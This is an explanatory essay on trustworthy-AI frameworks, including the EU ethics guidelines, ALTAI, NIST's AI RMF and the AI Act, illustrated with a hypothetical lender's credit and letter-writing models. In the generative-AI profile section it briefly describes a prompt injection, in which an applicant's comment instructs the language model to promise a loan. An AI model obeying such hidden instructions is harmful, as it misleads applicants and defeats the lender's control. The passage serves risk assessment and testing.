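# Trustworthy-AI development frameworks: what they ask of engineers and whether following them works

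## What a trustworthy-AI framework is and what would show that it works

A trustworthy-AI framework is a published set of aims, requirements or procedures for making AI systems reliable and ethically acceptable. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academic researchers write them. Companies mostly call the same work "responsible AI". Many early frameworks were lists of principles. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide, which broadly agreed on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

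Even with agreement on aims, engineers still lacked a method for achieving them. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) is an early account of this problem. Two of its criteria for a useful framework are that people can turn the principles into specific strategies for real systems and that a moderately skilled user can apply it.

### Kinds of framework

Six kinds are in common use, and they differ a good deal in how close they come to an engineer's daily work.

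- Statements of principle set out aims and leave the method open. The European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are an example.
- Risk procedures are sequences of activities for finding, measuring and reducing the harm a system could do. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is one, and organisations use it voluntarily. NIST (2026) has released a draft successor under the name SI Risk Management Framework, where SI is short for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI.
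- Certifiable management standards cover how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, so that an outside body can inspect the organisation and issue a certificate. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 belongs here.
- Company rules, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, bind a firm's own product teams.
- Documentation templates are sets of headings for developers to fill in. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended use and its limits. A datasheet describes a dataset and where it came from.
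- Test software computes measurements from a model and its data. *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020) gives AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas as examples, both of them toolkits for finding bias.

Some researchers use "framework" more narrowly. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for guidance on what to aim at and why, and call the practical instruments "tools". They warn that principles can be too general to act on, and that a tool can be so narrow that it covers only one definition of fairness at one stage of development. A firm is likely to need several kinds of guidance and tools together.

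Laws overlap with trustworthy-AI frameworks, but *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes the obligations in the EU's AI Act as externally imposed, whereas a firm usually chooses whether to adopt a framework. This difference is important because that choice causes much of the difficulty in finding out whether frameworks work.

### The lender, and four properties of its system

The example here is a hypothetical lender that uses a model trained on its past loans. The model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, based on details in the application such as income, existing debts and repayment history. The lender approves the loan if the estimate is above a cut-off. A separate language model drafts a letter to each refused applicant giving the reasons.

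The two systems can fail separately. The first may be sound while the letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal that was based on missed payments. The lender learns whether approved applicants repay but never whether refused applicants would have, so its records don't show which refusals were wrong.

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual, differ from the training data or come from an attacker. If the lender's model was trained only on loans from good years, it is robust if its estimates stay about as accurate in a recession. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in settings its developers did not expect.

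Fairness is harder to define, and NIST notes that ideas of it differ between cultures and applications. For example, two loan applicants with the same finances, one a man and one a woman, should get the same answer. Engineers often use a fairness metric, a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. A system can score well on such a metric and still be unfair because people with disabilities cannot use it, as would happen if the lender's application form did not work with a blind applicant's screen reader.

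Transparency means disclosing how developers built and tested a system and what they intend it for. The lender is transparent if it tells applicants that it uses a model in the decision and publishes a description of the model's training data. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a particular output. An applicant gets an explanation if her letter cites her high debts and those debts are what lowered her score. NIST uses "explainability" for how the system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, in terms that mean something to the user.

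A system can have some of these properties and lack others. The lender could, for example, publish a full and honest account of a model that discriminates. The properties can also conflict, as when the most accurate model is the hardest to explain. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, so two lenders could both follow the framework faithfully and release quite different systems. Saying that a lender followed the framework therefore describes only loosely what it did.

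### From text to outcome

A trustworthy-AI framework affects people such as loan applicants only indirectly. An organisation has to adopt it, engineers have to work differently as a result, the system they build has to have different properties, and those properties have to make a difference to the people the system affects. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) recommends writing down such a chain as a "theory of change", a series of causal statements that researchers can test one at a time.

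One example is a protocol for documenting datasets. If the people who create a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and practitioners read that record before choosing data, teams will train models only on suitable data. But the creators may not know which characteristics matter, or the practitioners may read the record and use unsuitable data anyway because they have nothing better.

The lender's chain can break in four places.

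The first is adoption. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. They found that awareness of responsible AI has clearly grown, but practitioners who recognise its values do not always prioritise them in daily work. The lender's board, for example, could endorse a framework but allow no time for it. There is also little guidance for the people who make such decisions. Among the tools for which Kuehnert and colleagues found some evidence of testing, 78.0% addressed developers and 18.3% addressed organisational leaders.

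A few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed looked at regulated fields, including finance. In practice, organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the expertise to do it. Practitioners also worry that documentation turns into a compliance exercise. At the lender, for example, someone might fill in the model card the day before release by copying the last one.

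Even careful work may not change the system. An engineer could run the fairness test properly and find a problem but have no authority to delay the release. Berman and colleagues point out that a toolkit can seem straightforward in a study and still produce findings that a practitioner cannot persuade the rest of the team to act on.

A better model may not lead to better results for people. Kuehnert and colleagues note that a model can meet one technical definition of fairness in testing and still be unfair in deployment. Loan officers might override the model's approvals for some applicants and not others. Applicants who are turned down might not understand the refusal letter, and so never challenge a mistake.

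All four steps together can be likely to fail even when each one is likely to succeed. For illustration, if each step succeeds 70% of the time, given that the one before it did, all four succeed only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So evidence about an early step, such as a survey showing wide adoption, supports only a weak conclusion about applicants. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) lists nine benefits that users of its risk framework can expect, all of them changes inside the organisation, such as clearer processes, better awareness and a stronger culture. NIST left the measurement of "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of systems to future work.

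### Usability, effectiveness and the ranking of evidence

Usability is how easily practitioners can apply a framework or tool. Effectiveness is how far using it causes the intended result in practice. Berman and colleagues add a third term, efficacy, for results under ideal experimental conditions. A fairness toolkit is usable if a lender's data scientists can learn it in an afternoon. It has efficacy if volunteers in a laboratory catch more problems with it than without it. It is effective if using it leads the lender to wrongly refuse fewer people.

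Usability matters because nobody benefits from a tool that engineers stop using, but it can conflict with effectiveness. Designers often want a responsible-AI tool to interrupt the usual way of working, whereas usability studies tend to favor tools that fit in with it. People may also trust a tool too much if it is very easy to use. Most of the evaluations that Berman and colleagues reviewed were about usability, and many tools have not been evaluated at all. Kuehnert and colleagues found evidence of a usability or effectiveness check for only 36.3% of 226 tools, even though they counted hypothetical case studies. They warn that untested tools may create a false sense of assurance.

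Evidence that a framework improves deployed systems comes in several grades. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly:

1. Self-report. Engineers or managers tell a researcher that the framework changed their work. Memory and the wish to look good both distort the answer, and an engineer seldom knows what happened to the applicants.
2. Observation. A researcher watches the team or reads its records. This shows what people did, but not what they would have done without the framework.
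3. Controlled experiment. A researcher assigns engineers at random to do the same task with or without the framework. This is good evidence of cause, though usually for a short, artificial task, and it tends to stop at the engineers' behaviour.
4. Before-and-after measurement. Someone measures the deployed system's errors before adoption and again afterwards. The evidence now concerns the real system, but the economy, the data and the underlying model may all have changed in the meantime.
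5. Comparison with systems built without the framework over the same period. Changes that affect every lender now drop out.

The methods are ordered by how much of the chain each can cover. A good experiment is better than a before-and-after measurement at the narrower task of showing cause, and the last method deserves its place in the order only if the two groups it compares were alike at the start.

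A method called difference-in-differences combines the last two. Suppose the lender adopts a framework, and the share of its refusal letters that give a wrong reason falls from 12% to 7%. At a similar lender without the framework, the share falls from 11% to 9% over the same months. The first lender improved by five percentage points, but two of those probably came from something that affected both lenders, such as better language models. The other three can be attributed to the framework, provided the two lenders would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

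Most published research is at the weak end of this scale. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The review included only studies with practitioners as participants, so it would have excluded papers that measured deployed systems without studying practitioners. The counts are therefore a better guide to how researchers study engineers than to what is known about the systems.

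### Selection bias

Suppose a researcher finds that lenders with a framework make fewer wrongful refusals than lenders without one. The framework may be the reason, but lenders with large, careful risk teams are more likely to adopt a framework, and they would probably have built better models anyway. This problem is called selection bias. Lenders that choose to adopt a framework differ from those that don't, and the researcher can mistake that difference for an effect of the framework.

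Mumtaz and colleagues used automated text analysis on 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, to look for signs that organisations had met duties such as the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release. The organisation's own monitoring had caught the failure in 24 cases, and outsiders, such as journalists and users, had found the other 456. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected cases as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

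Mumtaz and colleagues are cautious about treating this as strong evidence for monitoring. Organisations that monitor their systems may already be better governed, and failures that a firm finds and fixes quietly often never reach a public database. The researchers also counted how an incident came to light as one of the signs of compliance, so the scoring itself produces part of the gap.

Selection can also make a framework look worse than it is. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams that tested for fairness often did so in response to a public incident. If lenders adopt frameworks after a scandal, the adopters will start out worse than average. A lender that starts looking harder for errors will also record more of them.

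The same bias also occurs within a single company. Berman and colleagues note that researchers often recruit through their own networks, so the volunteers can be far keener on responsible AI than the people who would have to use the tool. Pressure from management or a workplace culture that already values ethics could also explain some of the tool's apparent success.

The remedy is to assign the framework on some basis other than a firm's own carefulness. A large lender could randomly choose which product teams use it, or introduce it in stages and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. If a regulator required a framework only of lenders above a certain size, researchers could compare lenders just above the line with those just below it. Berman and colleagues point to similar methods in education and health policy. They also explain that these methods are hard to carry over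 because software tools change mid-trial, working practices keep shifting, and the field has not settled which outcomes to measure or what would count as a control group.

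## The European Union's ethics guidelines and self-assessment list

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group had to write the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and a set of policy and investment recommendations (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). It had 52 experts, and the guidelines are not legally binding (Hughes-Jennett, *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A first draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, 2019, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*).

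The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and concentrated its advice on the ethical and robust parts. The guidelines have three chapters, which run from abstract to concrete. The first sets out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which combines transparency and explainability. The second turns the principles into seven requirements:

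1. Human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and override it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, errors and changed conditions, and has a fallback when it fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and check the quality of what they train on.
4. Transparency: developers can trace how the system reached a decision, explain it, and are open about the system's limits.
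5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and consult the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider energy use, jobs and democracy.
7. Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The third chapter is a list of questions for checking a system against these requirements.

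### From requirements to questions

The Commission piloted the question list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. They filled in online surveys, shared examples of good practice or, in fifty cases, gave in-depth interviews. These methods are good for finding confusing questions, but they can't show whether completing the list improves a system.

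The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the revised version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, in July 2020. It is a voluntary self-assessment, and the group recommends completing it with a mixed team that includes data scientists, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The team should first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. An online version produces a list of recommendations and a chart of scores for the seven requirements. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements.

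Three of the questions show how the list would work for the lender.

Under robustness, the group asks whether developers considered that a system's operation "can invalidate the data or assumptions it was trained on". The lender's model does this, because each new training set leaves out everyone the previous model refused. If the model wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants, later data will contain few of the people whose repayments would reveal the error. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see whether they repay. The question doesn't point engineers towards this remedy, and the lender could truthfully answer "yes" after discussing the problem at a single meeting.

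One fairness question on the list is "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" If 800 of every 1,000 male loan applicants and 600 of every 1,000 female applicants would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would treat creditworthy men and women alike, but approve 80% of men and 60% of women. To approve 70% of each, the lender would have to refuse 100 men who would have repaid and lend to 100 women who would not. The group leaves the lender to choose between treating creditworthy applicants alike and approving men and women at equal rates, though it also asks whether the developers consulted affected communities about the choice.

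Under transparency, the group asks, "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The lender's loan officers are users, while the document calls people affected by a decision "subjects". The lender could therefore answer "yes" after training its officers, even if the refusal letters were misleading. The group's introduction to the question is stricter, requiring that the people affected receive, as far as possible, an explanation they understand, so that they can contest the decision.

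How much work an honest "yes" takes depends largely on a question's wording, as these examples show.

| Subject of the question | The least the lender must do to answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming or penetration testing | Have testers attack the system, for instance with falsified applications |
| Logging of decisions | Record the decision on every application, ideally with the inputs and the model version |
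| Results with a low confidence score | Write a procedure, such as sending borderline applications to a loan officer |
| Metrics for the chosen definition of fairness | Compute at least one fairness metric |
| Other definitions of fairness | Discuss an alternative |
| Effect of the system on its own training data | Discuss the problem |

The first four rows describe something an engineer can build or run, while the last two can be satisfied by showing that somebody thought about the matter. Many other questions fall in between. They begin "Did you put in place" and let the organisation decide what the measure or process should contain. None of the questions on robustness, fairness or transparency has a pass mark. This is partly deliberate, because the group wanted the list to encourage reflection and expected organisations to adapt it to their sector.

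### Trials on real systems

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to a machine-learning driver-assistance system that was still in development. They found the list largely applicable, but concluded that developers of such systems could disregard specific parts on human agency and transparency. Their finding concerns the relevance of the questions to one project, and doesn't show that the list made the system safer. It also may not apply to the lender, since transparency is one of the things a refused applicant needs most.

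*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, published by Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud in September 2026, reports a more revealing trial. Four parties assessed the same product recommender on a Norwegian website for second-hand goods. Three were the researchers, who specialise in different fields, and the fourth was the company that runs the site, represented by a senior manager and a senior technical employee. The researchers practised on one requirement and discussed their differences before each completed the full list alone.

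The scores still varied widely. For transparency, one researcher's answers produced a score of zero, the other two scored around 3, and the company scored about 4. Fairness ranged from zero to about 3. The four assessments agreed mainly on robustness, which all of them scored low. Although the company's answers produced the highest transparency score, they produced only about 1 to 1.5 on robustness, fairness and accountability.

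Some of the disagreement came from missing information. The company had bought the recommender ready-made, and neither it nor the researchers knew much about the training data or the supplier's tests. ALTAI had no "don't know" option, so everyone had to guess. Some disagreement came from differences in values, because people with the same facts can disagree about whether a system is fair. Tokas and colleagues could not separate these causes. They concluded that ALTAI is useful for structuring a discussion, but that nobody should treat its scores as objective measurements.

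The tool's recommendations were relevant but generic. One was to provide a "stop button", which is hard to interpret for an online shop. The company said the exercise had helped "very little" in evaluating the recommender, because the questions seemed to be meant for firms that develop their own algorithms.

The study covered only one moderately important system, and the researchers warn against applying their specific findings to banking. But the problem of bought-in components probably applies there too. Even if the lender built its own credit model, it most likely bought the language model that writes its refusal letters, and would have to guess at many of the same answers.

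An open-source framework for health AI addresses another weakness of the guidelines, their lack of technical methods. Its developers made a grid that lists techniques and example code for each requirement and stage of development. The fairness techniques include reweighting, which makes under-represented groups count for more during training. The robustness techniques include checking whether incoming data have drifted away from the training data, which would help the lender notice the start of a recession. The grid covers four of the seven requirements. The developers left human oversight, societal well-being and accountability for later because these have no direct technical solution.

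They tested the code on two public datasets, one containing 101,768 hospital encounters with diabetic patients and the other 1,190 records on heart disease. The tests produced measurements of bias, accuracy and uncertainty, which showed that engineers can turn part of the guidelines into working code. They didn't compare developers with and without the framework, or study a system in use at a hospital.

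### Metzinger's criticism and the legal reply

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, was one of the guidelines' harshest critics. In 2019 he called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague" and argued that they used rhetoric to gloss over hard problems such as explainability, according to *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026).

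The group partly answers him in the 2020 list, where it admits that explaining why a model produced a particular output is "not always possible" and suggests other measures when it isn't, including traceability and clear communication about what the system can do. The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss. According to the group, the amount of explanation needed depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. The lender can't tell from this whether a letter naming the two main reasons for a refusal is enough.

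Defenders of the guidelines can reply that broad principles were a first step, and that binding law followed. The preamble to the AI Act is good evidence of a connection. *Recital 27*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites the 2019 guidelines and lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". The binding counterparts are mostly in Articles 9 to 15, which apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

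| Requirement in the guidelines | Closest match in Articles 9 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9, risk management; Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance; privacy is mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 11, technical documentation; Article 12, record-keeping; Article 13, information for deployers |
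| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, but only as duties to look for and deal with bias in data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Partly Articles 9, 11 and 12 |

Most of the requirements reached the law, though some became narrower. Fairness in the guidelines includes accessibility and consultation with affected communities, whereas Article 10 is about bias in data. Article 13 concerns information for the "deployer", the organisation that uses a system, so a lender that built its own credit model would be both the source and the recipient of that information. Loan applicants have to rely on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems.

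The overlap doesn't prove that the guidelines caused these articles. Dozens of other ethics documents had also called for transparency and fairness, and lawmakers might have arrived at a similar list without the expert group. The preamble is stronger evidence because lawmakers name the group's work there.

The law is also still vague. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and its instructions must declare its accuracy and the metrics used (European Commission, *Article 15*). This improves on ALTAI, where the equivalent question is only whether the organisation has a process for communicating accuracy. But the lender still has no figure for how much accuracy its model is allowed to lose in a recession. A legal analysis by Finck (2025) also identifies shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions,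 and difficulties in applying them to machine learning.

The reply therefore succeeds on one point, since the guidelines very probably helped decide which subjects the law covers. But they did much less to determine what an engineer has to achieve on each subject, which was closer to Metzinger's complaint.

### The high-risk rules in late 2026

The lender's credit model falls under these rules because the European Commission's *AI Act* cites credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cobalt, a law firm, the amendment entered into force on 27 July,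 six days before the original deadline.

Lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules weren't ready. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were pleased, but that from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite position to Metzinger's. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed this problem without fixing it.

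Under the amendment, systems already in use when the obligations begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the lender puts its model into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, Articles 9 to 15 may never apply to the model. The lender therefore has some reason to release the model early and avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would improve it.

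The amendment also removes a practical obstacle to bias testing, one that ALTAI's fairness questions don't address. To check whether its model discriminates by ethnicity, the lender needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally restricts. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, roughly the organisations that develop them, to process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, and lets providers begin these checks before the high-risk obligations apply.

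The detail missing from the Act is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A high-risk system that conforms to them counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both.

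The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and is separate from the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The other harmonised standards were still in development in October.

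The drafting process has also drawn criticism. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. Until the standards bodies finish, the lender's engineers have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is "appropriate", and may have to redo the work if the eventual standard is stricter.

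## NIST's risk management framework and its draft successor

The EU's guidelines start from the qualities a system should have. NIST's risk management framework lists similar qualities but gives more space to the work an organisation should do before and after it releases a system. Congress requested the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after workshops and public comment on earlier drafts. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suitable for organisations of any size in any sector.

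### Seven characteristics and four functions

Part 1 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

1. Valid and reliable: the system does what its developers intend, and keeps doing it.
2. Safe: it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment.
3. Secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events.
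4. Accountable and transparent: people can find out how it works and who answers for it.
5. Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how and why it produced an output.
6. Privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information.
7. Fair, with harmful bias managed: developers look for discrimination and reduce it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, so they form the base of the list. This heading also covers robustness. Suppose the lender's model predicted repayment no better than chance. It might still approve men and women at equal rates, and the lender could explain every score truthfully, but neither would help an applicant much.

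Part 2 covers four functions, which are groups of activities:

- Govern: set the organisation's policies, responsibilities and limits on risk.
- Map: work out what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test and monitor the system for those risks.
- Manage: decide what to do about them.

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation, while an engineer can apply the other functions to a single system. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes a result, for instance that someone has shown the system to be valid and reliable. The companion AI RMF Playbook has suggestions for achieving each result.

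### The lender works through the functions

Suppose the lender operates in the United States and adopts the whole framework.

Under Govern 1.1, the lender identifies the laws that apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Playbook's *Govern* chapter also warns of a tension within discrimination law. A neutral-looking rule that disproportionately harms a protected group has a "disparate impact", while deliberately treating people differently because of their group is "disparate treatment". Some methods for removing bias use demographic data, so they may reduce disparate impact in ways that count as disparate treatment. The lender would face this problem if it set a lower cut-off for women to equalise approval rates.

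Govern 1.3 concerns risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. NIST gives a common formula, risk ≈ impact × likelihood. On scales from 1 to 5, the lender might give a model failure in a recession an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, for a score of 10. Letters that give applicants the wrong reasons might have an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 8, so the lender would deal with the recession first. But that impact of 2 is based on the lender's own losses, which are small. If the lender counted the applicant's losses, the impact might be 4, which would raise the score to 16 and put the letters first.

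For Govern 1.5, NIST suggests assigning responsibility for incidents and giving affected people a way to contest a result. The lender could have a loan officer re-examine disputed refusals. For Govern 1.6, the lender keeps an inventory of its AI systems, with documentation and a contact for each. It should then be able to check quickly when a model last changed. This is especially useful for the language model, because the supplier may replace it.

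The Map function covers individual systems. Under Map 1.1 the lender records the credit model's purpose and setting, such as estimating repayment on personal loans. If the sales team later wants to use the same scores to set interest rates, the lender can see from the record that nobody has assessed that use. Map 4.1 covers the risks of components from outside suppliers. NIST suggests reviewing a supplier's test results, audit reports and contracts. If the supplier is willing to share them, this would help with the lack of information that hampered the Norwegian trial of ALTAI. Under Map 5.1 the lender estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm, using past incidents and the views of people outside the development team.

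The *Measure* function of NIST's framework has the most technical material. It recommends involving assessors who did not build the system, and writing down which risks the organisation will not measure and why.

Measure 2.5 concerns validity, which includes "construct validity", whether an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. The lender's training data might label a loan as bad if any payment was more than 90 days late. Someone who missed payments while in hospital and later repaid in full would then count as a bad borrower, and the model would be predicting punctuality as much as repayment. Validity also includes "external validity", whether results hold outside the training conditions. The lender could check this by testing the model on loans from an earlier recession.

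Engineers test explanations under Measures 2.8 and 2.9. NIST suggests using a model that people can understand directly, such as a decision tree, where possible. If the model is more complex, engineers should test whether the explanation matches what the model did, since a neat summary of a complicated calculation may be wrong. They should also test explanations on "decision subjects", the people a decision is about. This goes further than the ALTAI question, which is about explaining decisions to "users".

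Measure 2.11 sets out a procedure for fairness. The lender identifies possible harms and the groups that might suffer them, including groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women. It then calculates fairness metrics, looks for inputs, such as ZIP codes, that could stand in for group membership, and decides how large a difference between groups is acceptable and what to do about larger ones.

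Finally, the lender acts on its findings. Under Manage 1.1, it decides whether to go ahead with the system at all. For serious risks, NIST's *Manage* lists four responses under Manage 1.3: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. The lender could mitigate the risk of wrong reasons by having software compare each letter with the factors that lowered the applicant's score. It could transfer some of the cost to the supplier by contract, accept the risk and do nothing, or avoid it by dropping the language model. Under Manage 2.1, NIST suggests considering alternatives that don't use AI. A fixed template that inserts the two main reasons would do most of what the model does without ever inventing a reason.

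Manage 1.4 calls for documenting the remaining risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. The end users of the credit model are loan officers, so the lender could complete this step without considering the remaining risks to applicants, who have the most to lose from a wrong score.

### The generative-AI profile and the refusal letters

A profile is a version of the framework adapted to a sector or technology. On 26 July 2024, NIST published one for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and links suggested actions to the framework's subcategories.

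Several of the twelve risks apply to the refusal letters. "Confabulation" is NIST's term for confidently stated false content, such as a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal. The information security category includes instructions that an outsider hides in a system's input. For example, an applicant might write in the form's comment box that the letter must promise a loan next month, and the language model might comply. "Human-AI configuration" includes excessive trust, as when staff stop reading the letters because the first few hundred were fine. Other risks, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, do not apply to the letters.

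The profile is most useful here as a guide to what to test. Version 1.0 already covers accuracy in general terms, but an engineer focused on the credit model could easily treat the letter as mere formatting. Because the profile lists confabulation as a risk, the obvious test is to compare the stated reasons in a random sample of letters with the real ones.

Suppose the lender checks 300 letters and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year, a 1% error rate would mean 200 misleading letters a year. The profile has no numerical limit for acceptable errors.

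### Who sets the limits

In the main framework, too, NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance or set pass marks for the characteristics. In several places, the Playbook suggests that the organisation choose a limit.

| Subcategory | What NIST suggests | What the lender has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Put each system on a risk scale | Whose losses count, and which scores are high |
| Measure 2.4 | Set alerts for when live data differ from test data | How large a difference triggers an alert |
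| Measure 2.9 | Test whether explanations are accurate and understandable | How many applicants have to understand them |
| Measure 2.11 | Define acceptable differences between groups | The largest acceptable difference |
| Manage 1.1 | Weigh risks against benefits | Which findings would stop a release |

These choices can matter more than the procedure. Suppose two lenders test the same model on past borrowers and find that it would have refused 10% of the men who repaid and 16% of the women who repaid. The first lender allows a gap of at most three percentage points, so it has to change the model. The second allows up to eight and releases it. Both have done what NIST suggests under Measure 2.11. If 600 of every 1,000 female applicants would repay, as in the earlier example, and the test results held for them, the second lender would refuse 36 more creditworthy women per 1,000 female applicants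 than it would at the men's error rate.

There is a good case for this flexibility. NIST wrote one framework for all sectors, and a gap that is serious in lending may be trivial in a system that recommends films. A single limit would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Fixed targets also invite gaming, and NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics. NIST is not a regulator, so it can reasonably supply the method and leave the limits to bodies that know each sector.

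The argument against this is that the organisation choosing the limit often isn't the one harmed. The lender gains from releasing its model on time, while wrongly refused applicants bear much of the harm. Outsiders also can't tell a strict lender from a lax one without knowing each lender's limits.

Sector regulators have not necessarily filled this gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for bank examiners that covers AI in credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Its main principle is that controls could become stronger as the consequences of failure grow. But banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, and should control its risks through their existing risk management. If the lender were a national bank, the examiners' framework would apply mainly to the language model that writes its letters,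 while the OCC's general principles for model risk would cover the credit model.

On balance, the argument for flexibility justifies letting organisations choose different limits, but not letting them keep those limits private. NIST could ask organisations to publish their limits before they test. Under Govern 1.4 of the Playbook, NIST suggests having a policy on public disclosure of audits and test results, but a policy of disclosing very little would satisfy this.

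### One-off testing and continuous monitoring

A system can also pass every test before release and fail later. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, some true statements can't be proved from it. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others unprovable.

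NIST presents its proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update AI systems. The parallel with Gödel suggests that if no fixed set of safeguards can be complete, passing a fixed set of security tests can't show that a system has no weaknesses left. Organisations would therefore need to keep monitoring a system even after repairing it.

Testing before release is still useful. The proof shows that gaps exist, but not how common they are or how easily an attacker could find one. A lender that tests its letter-writing model with hidden instructions will still catch many problems with little effort. The proof also concerns security, but much of the lender's risk comes from ordinary economic change.

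There are practical reasons to monitor for that risk, and version 1.0 already included monitoring. Under Measure 2.4, NIST suggests comparing a system's performance in use with its test results and setting control limits, which are values that trigger an alert.

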